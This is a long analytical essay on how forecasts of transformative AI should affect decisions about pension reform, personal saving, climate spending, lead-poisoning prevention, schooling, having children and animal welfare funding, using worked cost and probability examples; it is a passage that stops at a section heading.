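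Changes to taxes and benefit levels are the easiest to postpone. If Congress waits until 2034 to close Social Security's 75-year gap, it will have 67 years to do so instead of 75. Ignoring interest, the yearly correction rises by 12%, from 4.42% of taxable pay to about 4.95%. The larger objection to waiting is that it is unfair to younger workers, who would have to make up for the smaller contributions of people who retire before 2034.

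Waiting also lets ordinary debt grow, and more debt raises interest rates. Swagel estimates that each extra percentage point on the debt ratio adds 0.015 percentage points to long-term rates. In the first row of the earlier table, twenty years without the boom would add 42 points to the debt ratio, which would raise rates by about 0.6 points. Once all the old bonds had matured, the government would be paying about 0.9% of GDP a year in extra interest because it had waited. It would also be more exposed to a sudden rise in rates, which would increase the deficit, then the debt, and then rates again.

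A lost decade costs an individual saver much more. A woman who saves $6,000 a year from 35 to 67 and earns 5% a year after inflation retires with about $450,000. If she follows Musk's advice not to save and only starts at 45, she ends up with about half as much, because the early contributions have the longest to grow. To catch up, she would have to save almost twice as much every year until she retired. If she saves from 35 and Musk turns out to be right, she has given up some spending in her thirties but still owns the money. Her savings might even be worth more than expected, since the shift from labour to capital that worries budget economists would enrich shareholders.

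### The cost of needless austerity

Governments can also lose by preparing too thoroughly for slow growth if the boom comes. Suppose Congress raises taxes in 2027 to close the whole Social Security gap, but an AI boom in 2035 would have closed it anyway. The gap is about 1.5% of GDP, so over those eight years workers would have paid about 12% of a year's GDP in extra taxes, or $3.8 trillion at today's prices.

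Most of that money would not be wasted, because public debt would be lower and a later government could return the difference through tax cuts. But the people receiving it would already be rich. If they were twice as rich as when they paid it, and an extra dollar did them half as much good, half the benefit would be lost. The loss would be greater if the government had saved money by cutting children's health care or schooling, because a tax cut in 2035 can't replace what those children missed.

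Some austerity will probably look necessary before anyone knows whether it was. *From AI productivity to lower debt?* (Klement, 2026) describes a study by the German development bank KfW, which found that steam engines, electricity and computers all generated excitement for years or even decades before productivity growth took off. If AI follows the same pattern, the retirement fund could run out in 2032 while people are excited about AI but it has brought in little extra revenue. Faster progress in AI research since the summer of 2026 makes a shorter wait more plausible, but the forecasters in the table published their estimates before METR reported that progress.

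Given these risks, a government should start early on changes that take decades and wait longer before changing taxes, which it can raise or cut quickly. Raising the pension age for people now in their thirties would cost almost nobody money before the 2050s, and a future Congress could cancel the increase if AI had made it unnecessary. A large tax rise in 2027 would impose its costs immediately, whether or not the boom comes.

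### Rules that adjust by themselves

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) compares scenarios with different combinations of productivity growth, inequality, job losses and capital income, and emphasises policies that are robust to uncertainty about which will occur. Legislators could design such a policy by writing the response to each outcome into law in advance, so that they don't have to agree on a forecast.

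Denmark, Finland and the Netherlands link the pension age to life expectancy. Under the Dutch rule, the pension age rises by eight months for each extra year of life expectancy. If medical progress is slow, the age barely moves. If AI helps people live three years longer, they work two years longer and have one more year of retirement. The link therefore protects the budget against one side effect of a successful boom, the 3 million extra people of retirement age in the Brookings paper. It doesn't address low birth rates, which raise the cost of pensions even if life expectancy stays the same.

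When the liabilities of Sweden's pension system exceed its assets (including the value of future contributions), pensions automatically grow more slowly than wages until the system balances again. This mechanism cut pensions in 2010, after the financial crisis, and lets them catch up when the economy recovers. A boom in wages would end the cuts without a vote, but a boom in profits alone would not help much, because contributions come from pay.

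Canada's pension plan adjusts automatically if the chief actuary finds that the contribution rate is too low and the federal and provincial finance ministers can't agree on a response. Contributions go up, and pensions stop rising with prices for three years. This gives the ministers a strong reason to agree. In the United States, the default is an abrupt cut in benefits when the reserves run out.

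Congress could adopt a milder rule that ties the payroll tax to Social Security's reserves. At the start of 2026, the combined reserves were 151% of a year's costs. For example, the tax could rise by 0.3 percentage points in every year that began with reserves below 150%, and fall by the same amount in every year that began with them above 200%. Without a boom, it would rise by 2.4 points over eight years, a little over half of the average gap. If AI raised wages quickly enough, the reserves would recover and the increases would stop, so workers would pay the full increase only if the economy stayed slow.

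Parliaments can weaken or repeal such rules when they become unpopular. The Dutch pension age was going to rise by a full year for each extra year of life expectancy, until a 2019 agreement reduced this to eight months. Sweden changed its formula to spread out pension cuts when they were about to begin. A politician who expects growth from AI to cover public spending soon will have another argument for suspending an unpopular rule, so the automatic increases need to be small enough that voters will accept them while they wait for that growth.

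## Cutting emissions while expecting AI to help

Some people hope that AI will solve climate change, just as some hope it will take care of the public debt. In October 2024, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was asked whether the world could power AI and still meet its climate targets. According to TechSpot, he replied that the world would miss them anyway "because we're not organized to do it", and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". A month earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had named "fixing the climate" as one of the triumphs that nearly limitless intelligence would make possible, according to Elsayed-Ali (2025).

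Schmidt has since co-founded Bolt, a company that will run data centres next to its own power plants. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Bolt will start with natural gas in West Texas, then add renewables and eventually, it hopes, nuclear power. In March, Schmidt (2026) argued that big technology companies should supply the power for their own AI, and noted that many Americans blame AI for their electricity bills.

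In *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, Marcus points to Schmidt's large financial stake in AI and asks whether the technology is valuable enough to society to justify the bet. Elsayed-Ali adds that Google and Microsoft promote AI as a tool for sustainability even though Google's emissions have grown by 48% since 2019 and Microsoft's by 29% since 2020, largely because of data centres.

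Schmidt was probably right about the targets. Evans (2026) reports in Carbon Brief that the International Energy Agency thinks the world is on course for at least 2.4 °C of warming this century. Warming could still return to 1.5 °C by 2100, but only after decades of higher temperatures that peak at 1.7 °C. Further cuts would still help after a missed target, because each extra tonne of emissions adds to the warming.

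### What ten years of delay adds

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45 °C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. Total emissions matter much more than their timing, because a large share of the gas stays in the air for centuries. When emissions stop, temperatures stay roughly where they are.

Suppose governments could cut emissions by 10 billion tonnes a year from 2027, about a quarter of the world's annual emissions, but wait until 2037 because they expect AI to find a cheaper way. The delay adds 100 billion tonnes of emissions, which cause about 0.045 °C of warming. That is only about 3% of the warming so far, but it is close to permanent, and a second decade of waiting would add as much again.

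People could take carbon dioxide back out of the air. At $100 a tonne, removing 100 billion tonnes would cost $10 trillion. That is about three years of the world's investment in energy, which the IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026) puts at $3.4 trillion for 2026. Removing carbon dioxide with machines currently costs several hundred dollars a tonne.

Whether waiting is a good bet depends on how AI affects that price. Suppose removal costs $20 a tonne if transformative AI comes early and $200 if it comes late, and that cutting emissions now costs $50 a tonne. Waiting then saves $30 a tonne if AI is early and loses $150 if it is late, so waiting is cheaper on average only if the chance of late arrival is below 30/180, or about 17%. The last column of the table discounts the $200 at 3% a year for twenty-five years, as if governments had invested money in advance to pay for the removal.

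| Cost of cutting a tonne now | Waiting is cheaper if the chance of late AI is below | The same, with late removal discounted |
|---|---|---|
| $20 or less | Never cheaper | Never cheaper |
| $50 | 17% | 40% |
| $80 | 33% | 79% |
| $100 | 44% | Always cheaper |

A funder who gives the fast and slow forecasters equal weight has a 31% chance of waiting more than twenty-five years for transformative AI. At these prices, she should make the $50 cut now if nobody is saving up for the removal, and could reasonably wait if somebody is. No government is saving for it. For a cut that costs less than $20, her timeline doesn't matter, because even the cheap removal that AI might bring would cost more.

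The table makes waiting look better than it is because it counts only the cost of removal and leaves out the harm the extra heat does in the meantime. Some of that harm, such as the loss of a species, is irreversible.

### Equipment that outlasts the wait

Ten years of waiting can also lock in emissions for much longer than ten years. A gas plant typically runs for about thirty years and a coal plant for forty or more, and many buildings last longer than either. Clean power also has a harder time competing with a plant that is already open. Suppose electricity from a new gas plant costs $60 per megawatt-hour, of which $30 is for fuel and upkeep. Solar power with batteries at $55 would beat a new gas plant, but it would have to cost less than $30 to close an existing one, because the owner has already spent the rest.

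This could almost double the warming caused by the delay in the earlier example. If the equipment responsible for the 10 billion tonnes lasts thirty years, its owners will replace about a third of it between 2027 and 2037. Without a policy to stop them, they might buy the same kind again. The new equipment would emit 3.3 billion tonnes a year and, on average, run for twenty-five years after the cuts began. That adds 83 billion tonnes, which brings the extra warming to about 0.08 °C. Governments could force owners to close their plants early, but would probably have to compensate them.

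In much of the world, companies already choose clean equipment when they build something new. The Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) finds that the harder problem in many regions is now shutting down existing equipment, above all coal plants in Asia. China installs as much renewable energy as the rest of the world combined, and India installs about a tenth as much as China.

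Buildings in hot countries are another case. Evans reports that the IEA expects world demand for cooling to overtake demand for heating this year, and to account for 40% of the growth in useful energy over the next decade. Shade and insulation are cheap to add to a block of flats before construction starts but cost far more to add twenty years later, and until then the residents' air conditioners use the extra power.

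### The case for waiting

Clean technology keeps getting cheaper. The Energy Transitions Commission notes that solar power, batteries and electric cars continue to outperform expectations. If the cost of cutting a tonne of emissions falls by 7% a year, the same money will cut twice as many tonnes ten years from now. AI could make costs fall faster by finding better battery materials or cheaper ways to capture carbon.

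Solar panels became cheap largely because manufacturers made so many of them and learned from it. One funder can wait for lower prices while others buy, but if everyone waits, prices will fall more slowly. The Commission calls the transition "a speed and delivery challenge, not a technology challenge", so better inventions may also be less useful than they sound. A better solar cell doesn't help a solar farm that is waiting for a grid connection. AI that could design, approve and build the grid would be much more useful, but it would be close to the transformative AI whose arrival date is uncertain.

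Growth is a better argument. The Commission estimates that climate damage already costs about 1% of world GDP. Suppose AI doubles the size of the world economy and damage rises to 3%. People would still be 94% richer than they would be today without any climate damage, and could afford sea walls, air conditioning and irrigation. But the money might not reach the people who need it most, since the LEAP experts expect only modestly faster growth in poorer countries even if AI progresses rapidly.

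The growth expected from AI also makes climate spending more attractive as a hedge, because early emissions cuts are most valuable if AI comes late. People would then face the same warming with much less money than if AI had come early, so each dollar of damage would hurt them more. If AI comes early, the world will be rich enough to cope with a good deal of extra warming.

Finally, the case for cutting emissions depends on how much good each dollar does, even though one funder's spending over a decade makes almost no difference to the climate. A foundation that spends $100 million a year for ten years, at $50 a tonne, prevents 20 million tonnes of emissions, about what the world emits in four hours. Nearly any charity makes a similarly small difference to the problem it works on, since a donor who pays for one clinic leaves most of the world's sick untreated.

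The funder's small budget does matter for choosing projects. A billion dollars is 0.03% of this year's energy investment, and much of that investment will continue without her. IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that renewables and nuclear power will supply half the world's electricity by 2030. If she pays for a solar farm that a bank would have financed anyway, her money doesn't reduce emissions any further.

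### The electricity that AI already uses

One downside of Schmidt's bet, higher electricity use, is already measurable. Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and AI-focused ones used 50% more, according to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. In November 2026, the agency projected that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, double the current level. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) attributes this figure to the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which counts policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force.

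Doubling in five years requires growth of about 15% a year, slightly below the 2025 rate, so the projection doesn't depend on growth speeding up further. It could still be too high or too low. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* finds that the power needed for each AI task is falling at a rate unprecedented in the history of energy. But more people are using AI, and agents use more power than simple questions do.

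The same publication reports that five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and will spend 75% more in 2026. The 2026 total would be at least $700 billion, about a fifth of what the world invests in energy. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, counts 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, and says that power grids are a tighter constraint than chips.

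Data centres would still use only about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, based on the total of 33,600 terawatt-hours in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. They would account for about 9% of the growth in demand between 2025 and 2030.

The IEA expects carbon dioxide emissions from data centres to rise by 70% by 2030 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). Their electricity use will double over the same period, so emissions per unit of electricity will fall by about 15%. Natural gas will supply around 60% of data centres' electricity in the United States, coal will supply nearly half in China, and renewables will supply about 70% in the European Union.

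If data centres now emit about 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, close to the world average for electricity, they produce some 200 million tonnes a year. A 70% rise would add 140 million. The postponed cut in the earlier example was 10 billion tonnes a year, about seventy times as much. So Schmidt has a point when he says that constraining AI would not save the climate. The more damaging part of his bet would be relaxing efforts everywhere else in the expectation that AI will solve the problem.

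The gas plants will also outlast the current enthusiasm for AI. One gigawatt of gas power that runs 80% of the time emits about 2.8 million tonnes of CO2 a year, or 84 million over thirty years. If investors lose faith in AI, the owners of a plant like the one Bolt is planning could instead sell its power to the grid for little more than the price of its fuel, competing with solar farms.

### Which climate spending is a good hedge

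The best climate hedges are cheap and influence equipment that will last for decades. For example, a foundation might spend $10 million on advice and analysis for an Asian government, and so raise by five percentage points the chance that the government cancels a one-gigawatt coal plant in favour of clean power. Running 60% of the time for forty years, the plant would emit about 190 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The grant would prevent 9.5 million tonnes on average, at about a dollar each. If the plant would have opened in 2030 and AI made coal obsolete in 2037, the cost would rise to $6 a tonne. Removing carbon dioxide with AI's help might cost $20 a tonne, so the grant is worth making even for someone who is fairly sure that AI will come early. The five-point figure is a guess, but if AI comes late, even one point would be enough, at about $5 a tonne.

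Building codes in hot countries are attractive for the same reason. Grid connections are useful on any timeline, because solar and wind farms need them if AI comes late and data centres need them if it comes early.

Research on carbon removal or clean steel is closer to a pure hedge. If AI researchers arrive soon, they might make it redundant within a few years. If they don't, the world will badly need these technologies, and bringing their costs down takes years of test plants. In the earlier example, research that cut the late price of removal from $200 to $150 a tonne would save $5 trillion on 100 billion tonnes.

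Paying several hundred dollars a tonne for carbon removal today is a poor hedge, because the same machines could remove the same tonnes in 2045. The exception is a purchase that helps make a new method cheaper. Subsidising expensive low-carbon fuel for existing aircraft has a similar weakness, since an airline can switch fuels in any year. A city can also wait to build a sea wall for the sea levels of 2090, provided it keeps the land free.

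## Childhood lead exposure, schooling and the decision to have children

A programme that stops lead poisoning twenty years late protects different children, because those who were small in the meantime have grown up with the damage. This differs from building a sea wall, which can still protect the same land if a city builds it twenty years late.

The World Health Organization estimates that more than 800 million children have unsafe levels of lead in their blood (Shetty 2026, *Over 800 Million Children Have Unsafe Lead Levels In Their Blood*). The lead comes from paint, cookware, cosmetics, spices and informal recycling, and a child can take it in without obvious symptoms.

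### What lead does to a child's brain

Lead behaves chemically like calcium, which nerve cells use to signal to one another, and it disrupts those signals. In the first years of life, the signals help determine which connections between cells grow and which disappear. Young children also absorb four to five times as much of the lead they swallow as adults do. Open Philanthropy lists the effects as slower cognitive development, less education, learning disabilities, shorter attention spans and behavioural disorders.

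Doctors can remove some of the lead from a child's body, but no known treatment repairs the damage. In an American trial in the 1990s, doctors gave 780 toddlers with high blood lead either a placebo or a drug that helps the body excrete lead. The drug lowered blood lead, but the children who took it scored no better on later intelligence tests than those who took the placebo. The drop was modest and partly temporary, so the trial doesn't rule out that another treatment could work. For now, parents and funders have to rely on prevention.

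Prevention can work quickly. After a 2019 study found lead in Bangladeshi turmeric, the country's food safety authority began fining and monitoring sellers, and a follow-up study suggests that blood lead levels fell by about 30%. In Malawi, the charity Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP) helped the government test paint, and the market share of paint containing lead fell from 67% to 24% in two years. LEEP now works in 40 countries, which account for 76% of births in low- and middle-income countries, according to its *2025 in Review*.

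The benefits arrive later than the drop in exposure. Some come within a few years, such as fewer premature births and more attentive pupils. Lead also raises adults' blood pressure and damages their hearts and kidneys, and WHO's *Countries move to accelerate action against lead poisoning* (2026) estimates that it contributes to more than 3.5 million deaths a year. Many of the deaths that a programme prevents would have occurred well in the future. Coefficient Giving's *Multidonor funds* projects that five years of lead-free turmeric in Bangladesh will prevent exposure that would "eventually" have killed 20,000 people. The extra earnings of people who escaped lead as toddlers come later still.

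### How much of the case depends on late arrival

Suppose a lead programme does $1,000 worth of good if AI never comes, with $300 arriving within about five years and $700 as adult earnings. This split is illustrative and leaves out the deaths prevented in between. The table multiplies the early part by S(5) and the earnings by S(25), using the two forecasts from earlier. The last column assumes that 30% of the earnings benefit remains if AI comes first, because a healthy brain is worth having even when wages no longer matter.

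| Weight on the fast forecaster | Early benefits | Adult earnings | Total | Total if 30% of the earnings benefit survives early AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $60 | $21 | $81 | $285 |
| 75% | $114 | $119 | $233 | $407 |
| 50% | $168 | $217 | $385 | $530 |
| 0% | $276 | $413 | $689 | $775 |

The programme keeps 8% of its ordinary value on the fast forecast, mostly from the early benefits, and 69% on the slow forecast. Using S(25) slightly overstates the programme's value, because a two-year-old protected in 2027 will be only 27 in 2052, with most of a working life ahead.

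For the fast forecaster, the last column matters more than any plausible change in her timeline. The programme is worth more than three times as much to her if she thinks an undamaged brain is valuable in a world without jobs, but she should count less than 30% of its benefit if she expects AI to discover how to repair the damage.

Low costs can also make up for a low survival probability. Philanthropists now spend more than $70 million a year on lead, or about nine cents for each affected child. Suppose a campaign against lead paint costs $4 for every child it protects, and each child later earns an extra $20 a year for forty years. At a discount rate of 4%, those earnings are worth about $200 today. Multiplying by S(25) leaves $62 with equal weights and $6 on the fast forecast, so the benefit exceeds the $4 cost even on the fast forecast, though pain relief might still be a better use of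 the money.

The $20 figure is the weakest number in that calculation. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors' *Eliminating Lead Poisoning Innovation Fund* (2024) attributes 20% of the gap in educational outcomes between rich and poor countries, and at least $1.4 trillion in lost world GDP, to lead. But Coefficient Giving found the evidence on education and income unclear enough to commission new studies. In June 2026, it and the Center for Global Development offered up to $5 million for more research, and the announcement, Center for Global Development's *Round 2* (2026), acknowledges that much is still unknown.

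### Tuna's regret and the Lead Exposure Action Fund

Cari Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving and, with her husband Dustin Moskovitz, gives away their fortune through the foundation Good Ventures. In the Stanford PACS interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, she says she wishes they had moved faster on lead. They identified it as a possible focus in 2019 but were "slow to act", partly because they decided to wait for more data. She says the harm to children is irreversible and "those are years we can't get back".

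Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) launched its lead programme in October 2023. It estimates that half the children in low- and middle-income countries have blood lead above the level at which American authorities used to recommend action. About 120 million children are born in these countries each year, so roughly 60 million of them would have blood lead above that level. A programme that protected 1% of those 60 million each year would have helped 2.4 million children over four years.

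The wait did have some value. Coefficient Giving doubted at first that anyone could reduce lead exposure cheaply on a large scale, and the early results were much better than it expected. But it learned this largely by making small exploratory grants in South Asia and Malawi. Tuna doesn't mention AI as a reason for the delay. A funder who held back because she expected AI to solve the problem would lose the same years and might learn less in that time.

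Philanthropists spent only about $15 million a year on lead exposure before Open Philanthropy launched the Lead Exposure Action Fund in September 2024. The fund grew out of a coalition of twelve partners and began with $104 million in commitments, to be spent by the end of 2027. Good Ventures gave $20 million of that over four years, according to Open Philanthropy's *LEAF*. The fund pays for measuring exposure, removing its main sources, and persuading governments and donors to take lead seriously. It has made more than 20 grants so far, worth over $60 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *Lead Exposure Action Fund*.

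### Schooling when parents expect automation

A child loses nothing by avoiding lead, but school takes years that the child could spend in other ways. In *My kids won't be workers*, Yadav recalls growing up assuming that education was for becoming a worker. Yadav now expects AI to do most work and doubts that any children they have will ever need a job. The essay's most persuasive example is Kota, the Indian city where 300,000 students a year cram for engineering and medical entrance exams, often for eighteen hours a day. If AI eliminates those careers, the students will have given up much of their youth for nothing.

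That is a good argument against cramming but a much weaker one against learning to read. Reading is useful whether or not anyone pays for it, and later lessons depend on it, so a child who misses the early years of school falls further behind each year. Adults can learn to read too, but if AI is late they will still need to earn, and few can afford to stop for several years to catch up on a whole education. In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Julia Wise (2024) says she doesn't want to be someone who "fails to prepare my children for the fairly normal future ahead of them". She thinks she may be wrong about AI altogether, or only about its timing.

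For the foundation whose schools were twice as good as pain relief, weighting the two forecasters equally gives an S(20) of 0.36. The schools then score 0.72 if early AI makes them worthless and 1.10 if 30% of their value survives, compared with 1 for pain relief. The board member's objection therefore depends on whether she thinks schools do anything besides raise wages.

A few students have already acted on forecasts that AGI will arrive soon. Landymore, in *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*, quotes one who left because she was "concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI", and notes that many others are leaving to join AI startups. Briefly's summary of the story, which has the same title, includes a different argument, that if AI is about to automate your career by the end of the decade, each year at college leaves you one less year to work. These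 anecdotes show that some students reason this way, but they can't establish how common it is.

The argument about short careers holds only if paid work is very likely to end soon. Suppose an 18-year-old can earn $30,000 a year now, or $50,000 a year after four years of college that cost $15,000 each. If paid work ends in six years, skipping college brings in $180,000 and attending brings in $40,000 after tuition. If paid work lasts another forty-five years, the totals are $1.35 million and $1.99 million. Ignoring interest, skipping college is better on average only if the chance that paid work ends in six years is above 82%. The fast forecaster gives about that chance of transformative AI arriving within six years, but its arrival might not end paid work immediately. With equal weights, the chance of arrival within six years is about 45%.

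Leaving college is less final than it looks because a student can often go back at 25, but an eight-year-old taken out of school has no similar option.

### Deciding whether to have children

Some people who expect transformative AI to arrive early have also changed their plans about having children, or wonder whether they should. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes how Molly Kinder stopped abruptly on the walk home from her children's school when she read AI insiders' warnings about human extinction.

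People with similar forecasts have made opposite choices. In a forum discussion, *Is the AI timeline too short to have children*, one parent said they were not having a second child because their forecast had risen from a 30% chance by 2040 to more than 70%. Another participant had worked for about four years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about AI, and was having a child that year. Yadav would prefer to wait to have children until AGI has arrived and its effects are visible.

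Some people who are inclined to wait or to decide against children fear that a child's life would be cut short, and the person who began the discussion asked whether a childhood without hope for the future could be happy. Others point out that the hardest part of parenting comes first and many of the rewards come later, so a couple who expect disaster in two years might not want to spend those years on pregnancy and a newborn. People who work on AI risk also worry about losing time for that work.

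Several parents replied that young children enjoy books and games without thinking about the future, and that a happy childhood is good whatever comes after it. One compared the risk to smallpox, which killed many children for centuries while people still had families. Another participant objected that smallpox threatened each child separately, while an AI catastrophe would kill all of them at once. In a different thread, *Would you have a baby in 2024*, a parent of four said they would not let AI risk rule out having children.

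*Maybe AI risk shouldn't affect your life plan all that much* argues for discounting all such forecasts heavily because predictions about technology are unreliable. Recent experience supports the claim that they are unreliable more than it supports discounting them, since most forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress.

Surveys offer little evidence that AI has changed many people's decisions about having children. *Young adults want relationships, children and hopeful futures* (2026), from the United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA), covers 108,926 internet users aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries and territories, though the sample does not represent any country's population. In the survey, 72% call money and housing an important barrier to having children, and AI is not among the barriers listed. In an earlier UNFPA survey, 19% cited fear for the future, such as climate change and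 war, and 21% cited job insecurity, according to UN News (2025). Expectations about AI could contribute to both answers, but the figures don't isolate their effect.

Biology limits how long anyone can wait for the forecasts to become clearer. The French demographer Henri Leridon estimated in 2004 that 91% of women who start trying to conceive at 30 will do so naturally within four years and carry the child to birth. The figure falls to 84% at 35 and 64% at 40. Men's fertility declines more slowly. Freezing eggs can extend the time available, but it doesn't guarantee a birth.

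A 32-year-old woman who wants to see the effects of transformative AI before deciding whether to have a child has about a 15% chance of still waiting at 40 on the fast forecast, 50% with equal weights and 87% on the slow one. If she waits, she may never have a child she wanted. But having a child is just as permanent, and someone who expects a catastrophe may find that decision harder to live with. How much weight she should give each possibility depends on what she wants from her life, which these probabilities don't measure.

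### Windows that later wealth cannot reopen

If governments delay climate policy or pension reform, a richer society can later pay to undo part of the harm. In 2045 it could also remove lead from every market and build excellent schools, but these would benefit the children of 2045, when today's children will be adults. The chance to protect a particular toddler's brain from lead, teach a particular eight-year-old or have a child at 35 ends when that person reaches a certain age.

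Transformative AI might reopen some of these windows by repairing brains, teaching adults quickly or extending fertility. But if it arrives late, the people who relied on it will have missed their chance and will have no such technology to help them. Protecting children from lead is therefore an unusually good hedge, because it costs little and prevents a loss that money could not make up for without transformative AI.

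A mistaken forecast also often harms people other than the person who made it. Someone who stops saving for retirement because they expect transformative AI soon mainly risks their own comfort, but a funder who postpones a lead programme for the same reason puts children at risk who had no say in the decision. This is a reason to require stronger evidence before waiting.

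## Animal welfare projects that take ten years or more

Donors who want to help animals can buy machines that stun farmed shrimps before slaughter, which make a difference within a year or two, or fund a new science of wild animal welfare, which may take fifteen years to matter. Harris (2025), in *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*, lists a shift towards immediate results among the reasonable responses to transformative AI arriving early.

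### Stunning shrimps or building a science

Farmers raise more than 440 billion shrimps a year. They have traditionally killed them in ice slurry or left them to suffocate in air, which can take many minutes and possibly hours, according to SeafoodSource's *UK nonprofit ensuring viability of shrimp welfare commitments through electrical stunner agreements*. The Shrimp Welfare Project, a British charity, gives large producers free machines that stun shrimps with electricity before slaughter, and persuades supermarkets to demand stunned shrimps. The charity estimates in *Shrimp Welfare Project's path to helping 100 billion shrimps per year* that each dollar helps 1,400 shrimps a year. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Shrimp Welfare Project* (2025) puts the total at about 10,000 shrimps per dollar, with very high uncertainty.

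At 1,400 shrimps a year, a dollar spent on stunning takes about seven years to help 10,000, so even this quick option depends partly on when AI arrives. If transformative AI would end the benefit, linear interpolation between the survival probabilities given earlier implies that stunning keeps about 42% of its value on the fast forecast and 68% with the two forecasters weighted equally. A project that delivers all its benefit in its fifteenth year keeps 5% and 41% respectively. Some of the supermarkets' promises will also take years to fulfil. SeafoodSource reports that Aldi Süd has set a 2035 deadline for stunning all its farmed shrimps.

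The benefit also depends on how well the stunning machines work. In *Behavioural and neurological profiles after electrical stunning and cold shock*, Somerville, Ellis and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of shrimps that they stunned in water and then put in ice slurry. Some flicked their tails again in the ice, most often those that had received a weaker electric field for only five seconds. The researchers could confirm that a shrimp was insensible only if it didn't react to the cold. A stronger field for twenty seconds made a reaction less likely, so a farm that sets its machine badly may do much less good than the estimates assume.

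Wild Animal Initiative (WAI), an American charity founded in 2019, has a much longer plan. Scientists don't know how to measure the welfare of most wild species, or how helping one species would affect the others around it. WAI funds academics to find out, and wants the subject to become a scientific field with its own institutions and funding that comes mostly from others. In the forum discussion *Wild Animal Initiative: When does research become impact?*, WAI's science director hoped to achieve in 15 to 20 years what generally takes 50 to 80, and six of those years had already passed.

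The critic who began the discussion could find no intervention or policy change from WAI's research so far. WAI's staff expected advice on making gardens more pleasant for birds within one or two years, and a contraceptive to replace rat poison within four to seven. The critic thought the bird advice was a poor return on millions of dollars. WAI answered that it had never sought quick interventions, and that the few anyone can evaluate with confidence today have very limited effects.

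Animal Charity Evaluators' *Wild Animal Initiative* (2025) calculates that $1 million of the charity's spending produces, among other things, about six peer-reviewed papers and one newly validated measure of welfare. The reviewers could not reliably estimate how much suffering this prevents, which depends largely on whether wildlife managers and policymakers ever act on the research. A speculative model suggested that the charity might be competitive with those that help animals directly, but the reviewers gave it little weight. A donor therefore can't choose between them by comparing numbers alone.

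### Three reasons to think AI makes the work pointless

In July 2025 Clatterbuck and arvomm, writing for the research group Rethink Priorities, examined three arguments that AI makes work on other causes nearly useless. The one they had heard most often is that aligned AI will solve the problem. In factory farming, it might invent a way to grow meat from cells at a fraction of the usual price. They replied that companies would still need years to build the plants, that people have been reluctant to eat such meat, and that the meat industry will use AI to defend itself, an obstacle that work on malaria doesn't face. An AI aligned with what most people want today might even help factory farms expand.

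A commenter thought the cultured meat plants could go up within a couple of years of AI designing an efficient process, because AI would save years of trial and error and investors who had grown rich from AI could pay for many plants at once. Rethink Priorities conceded that construction was a weak part of its case and put more weight on laws and customs, though it accepted that very cheap cultured meat might change customs quickly. But a ban on selling cultured meat would work however cheap the meat became, so AI could make a campaign to keep it legal more valuable.

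*The future will be weirder than that* argues that factory farming could not survive transformative AI. Its author sees two plausible futures, one in which AI progress slows and one in which superintelligence makes the world unrecognisable. If that is right, a campaign against cages achieves nothing after transformative AI arrives, but it still helps every hen that leaves a cage before then, and it keeps its full value if progress slows.

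The second argument is that misaligned AI will kill everyone, so nothing else matters. Clatterbuck and arvomm pointed out that a nuclear war would also ruin most other projects, yet few people think we should work only on preventing one. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, work on animals still matters in the other 90% of cases. This reply is much weaker for someone who puts the chance at 80%, because a slow project would then lose four-fifths of its value even before counting other risks.

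The last argument is that AI will disrupt so much that current plans will become obsolete, so donors should save their money until things settle down. Rethink Priorities answered that some knowledge will last, such as what makes a chicken suffer, and that a cause loses its experts if work stops. It also suggested that if nobody knows whether AI will help or hinder a plan, the two possibilities may cancel out. That overrates existing plans, because disruption can take away more value than it can add. For example, a supermarket's promise to sell only cage-free eggs becomes worthless if the chain closes, but its value doesn't double if the chain prospers.

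In *Transformative AI and wild animals*, WAI's strategy director takes seriously the risk that AI could make WAI's work obsolete. The director expects the field to need about twenty years to mature, and thinks building it in universities becomes somewhat less valuable if AI arrives before then. Researchers could then leave computer models of animal welfare to AI and concentrate on work it can't do until robots improve, such as taking blood samples and testing measures of stress. Academic respectability would also still help to persuade officials to take wild animals' welfare seriously, since few have heard of the idea. The director admits that this argument is "suspiciously convenient" for an academic. But data on wild animals would be useful to an AI that had none, so some of WAI's work would probably keep its value.

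Another commenter objected that Rethink Priorities had answered the wrong argument, because the main reason to put AI first is its importance, which could hold even if AI left the value of animal welfare work unchanged. Clatterbuck and arvomm replied that they had deliberately set aside the comparison between the two causes. The objection is decisive against citing their essay as a reason to fund shrimp welfare instead of AI safety. It matters less to a donor who has already decided to help animals, because she is choosing between projects whose value AI might reduce to different degrees.

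The commenter who suggested a loss of 50 to 90% also said that AI doesn't have to make other work useless to justify moving money. Suppose an animal project would do three times as much good per dollar as the best available AI project if AI had no effect on it. It would still be 1.5 times as good after losing half its value, but only 0.3 times as good after losing 90%, in which case the donor should switch. The break-even loss is about 67%, which is within the commenter's range.

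### Risks that have nothing to do with AI

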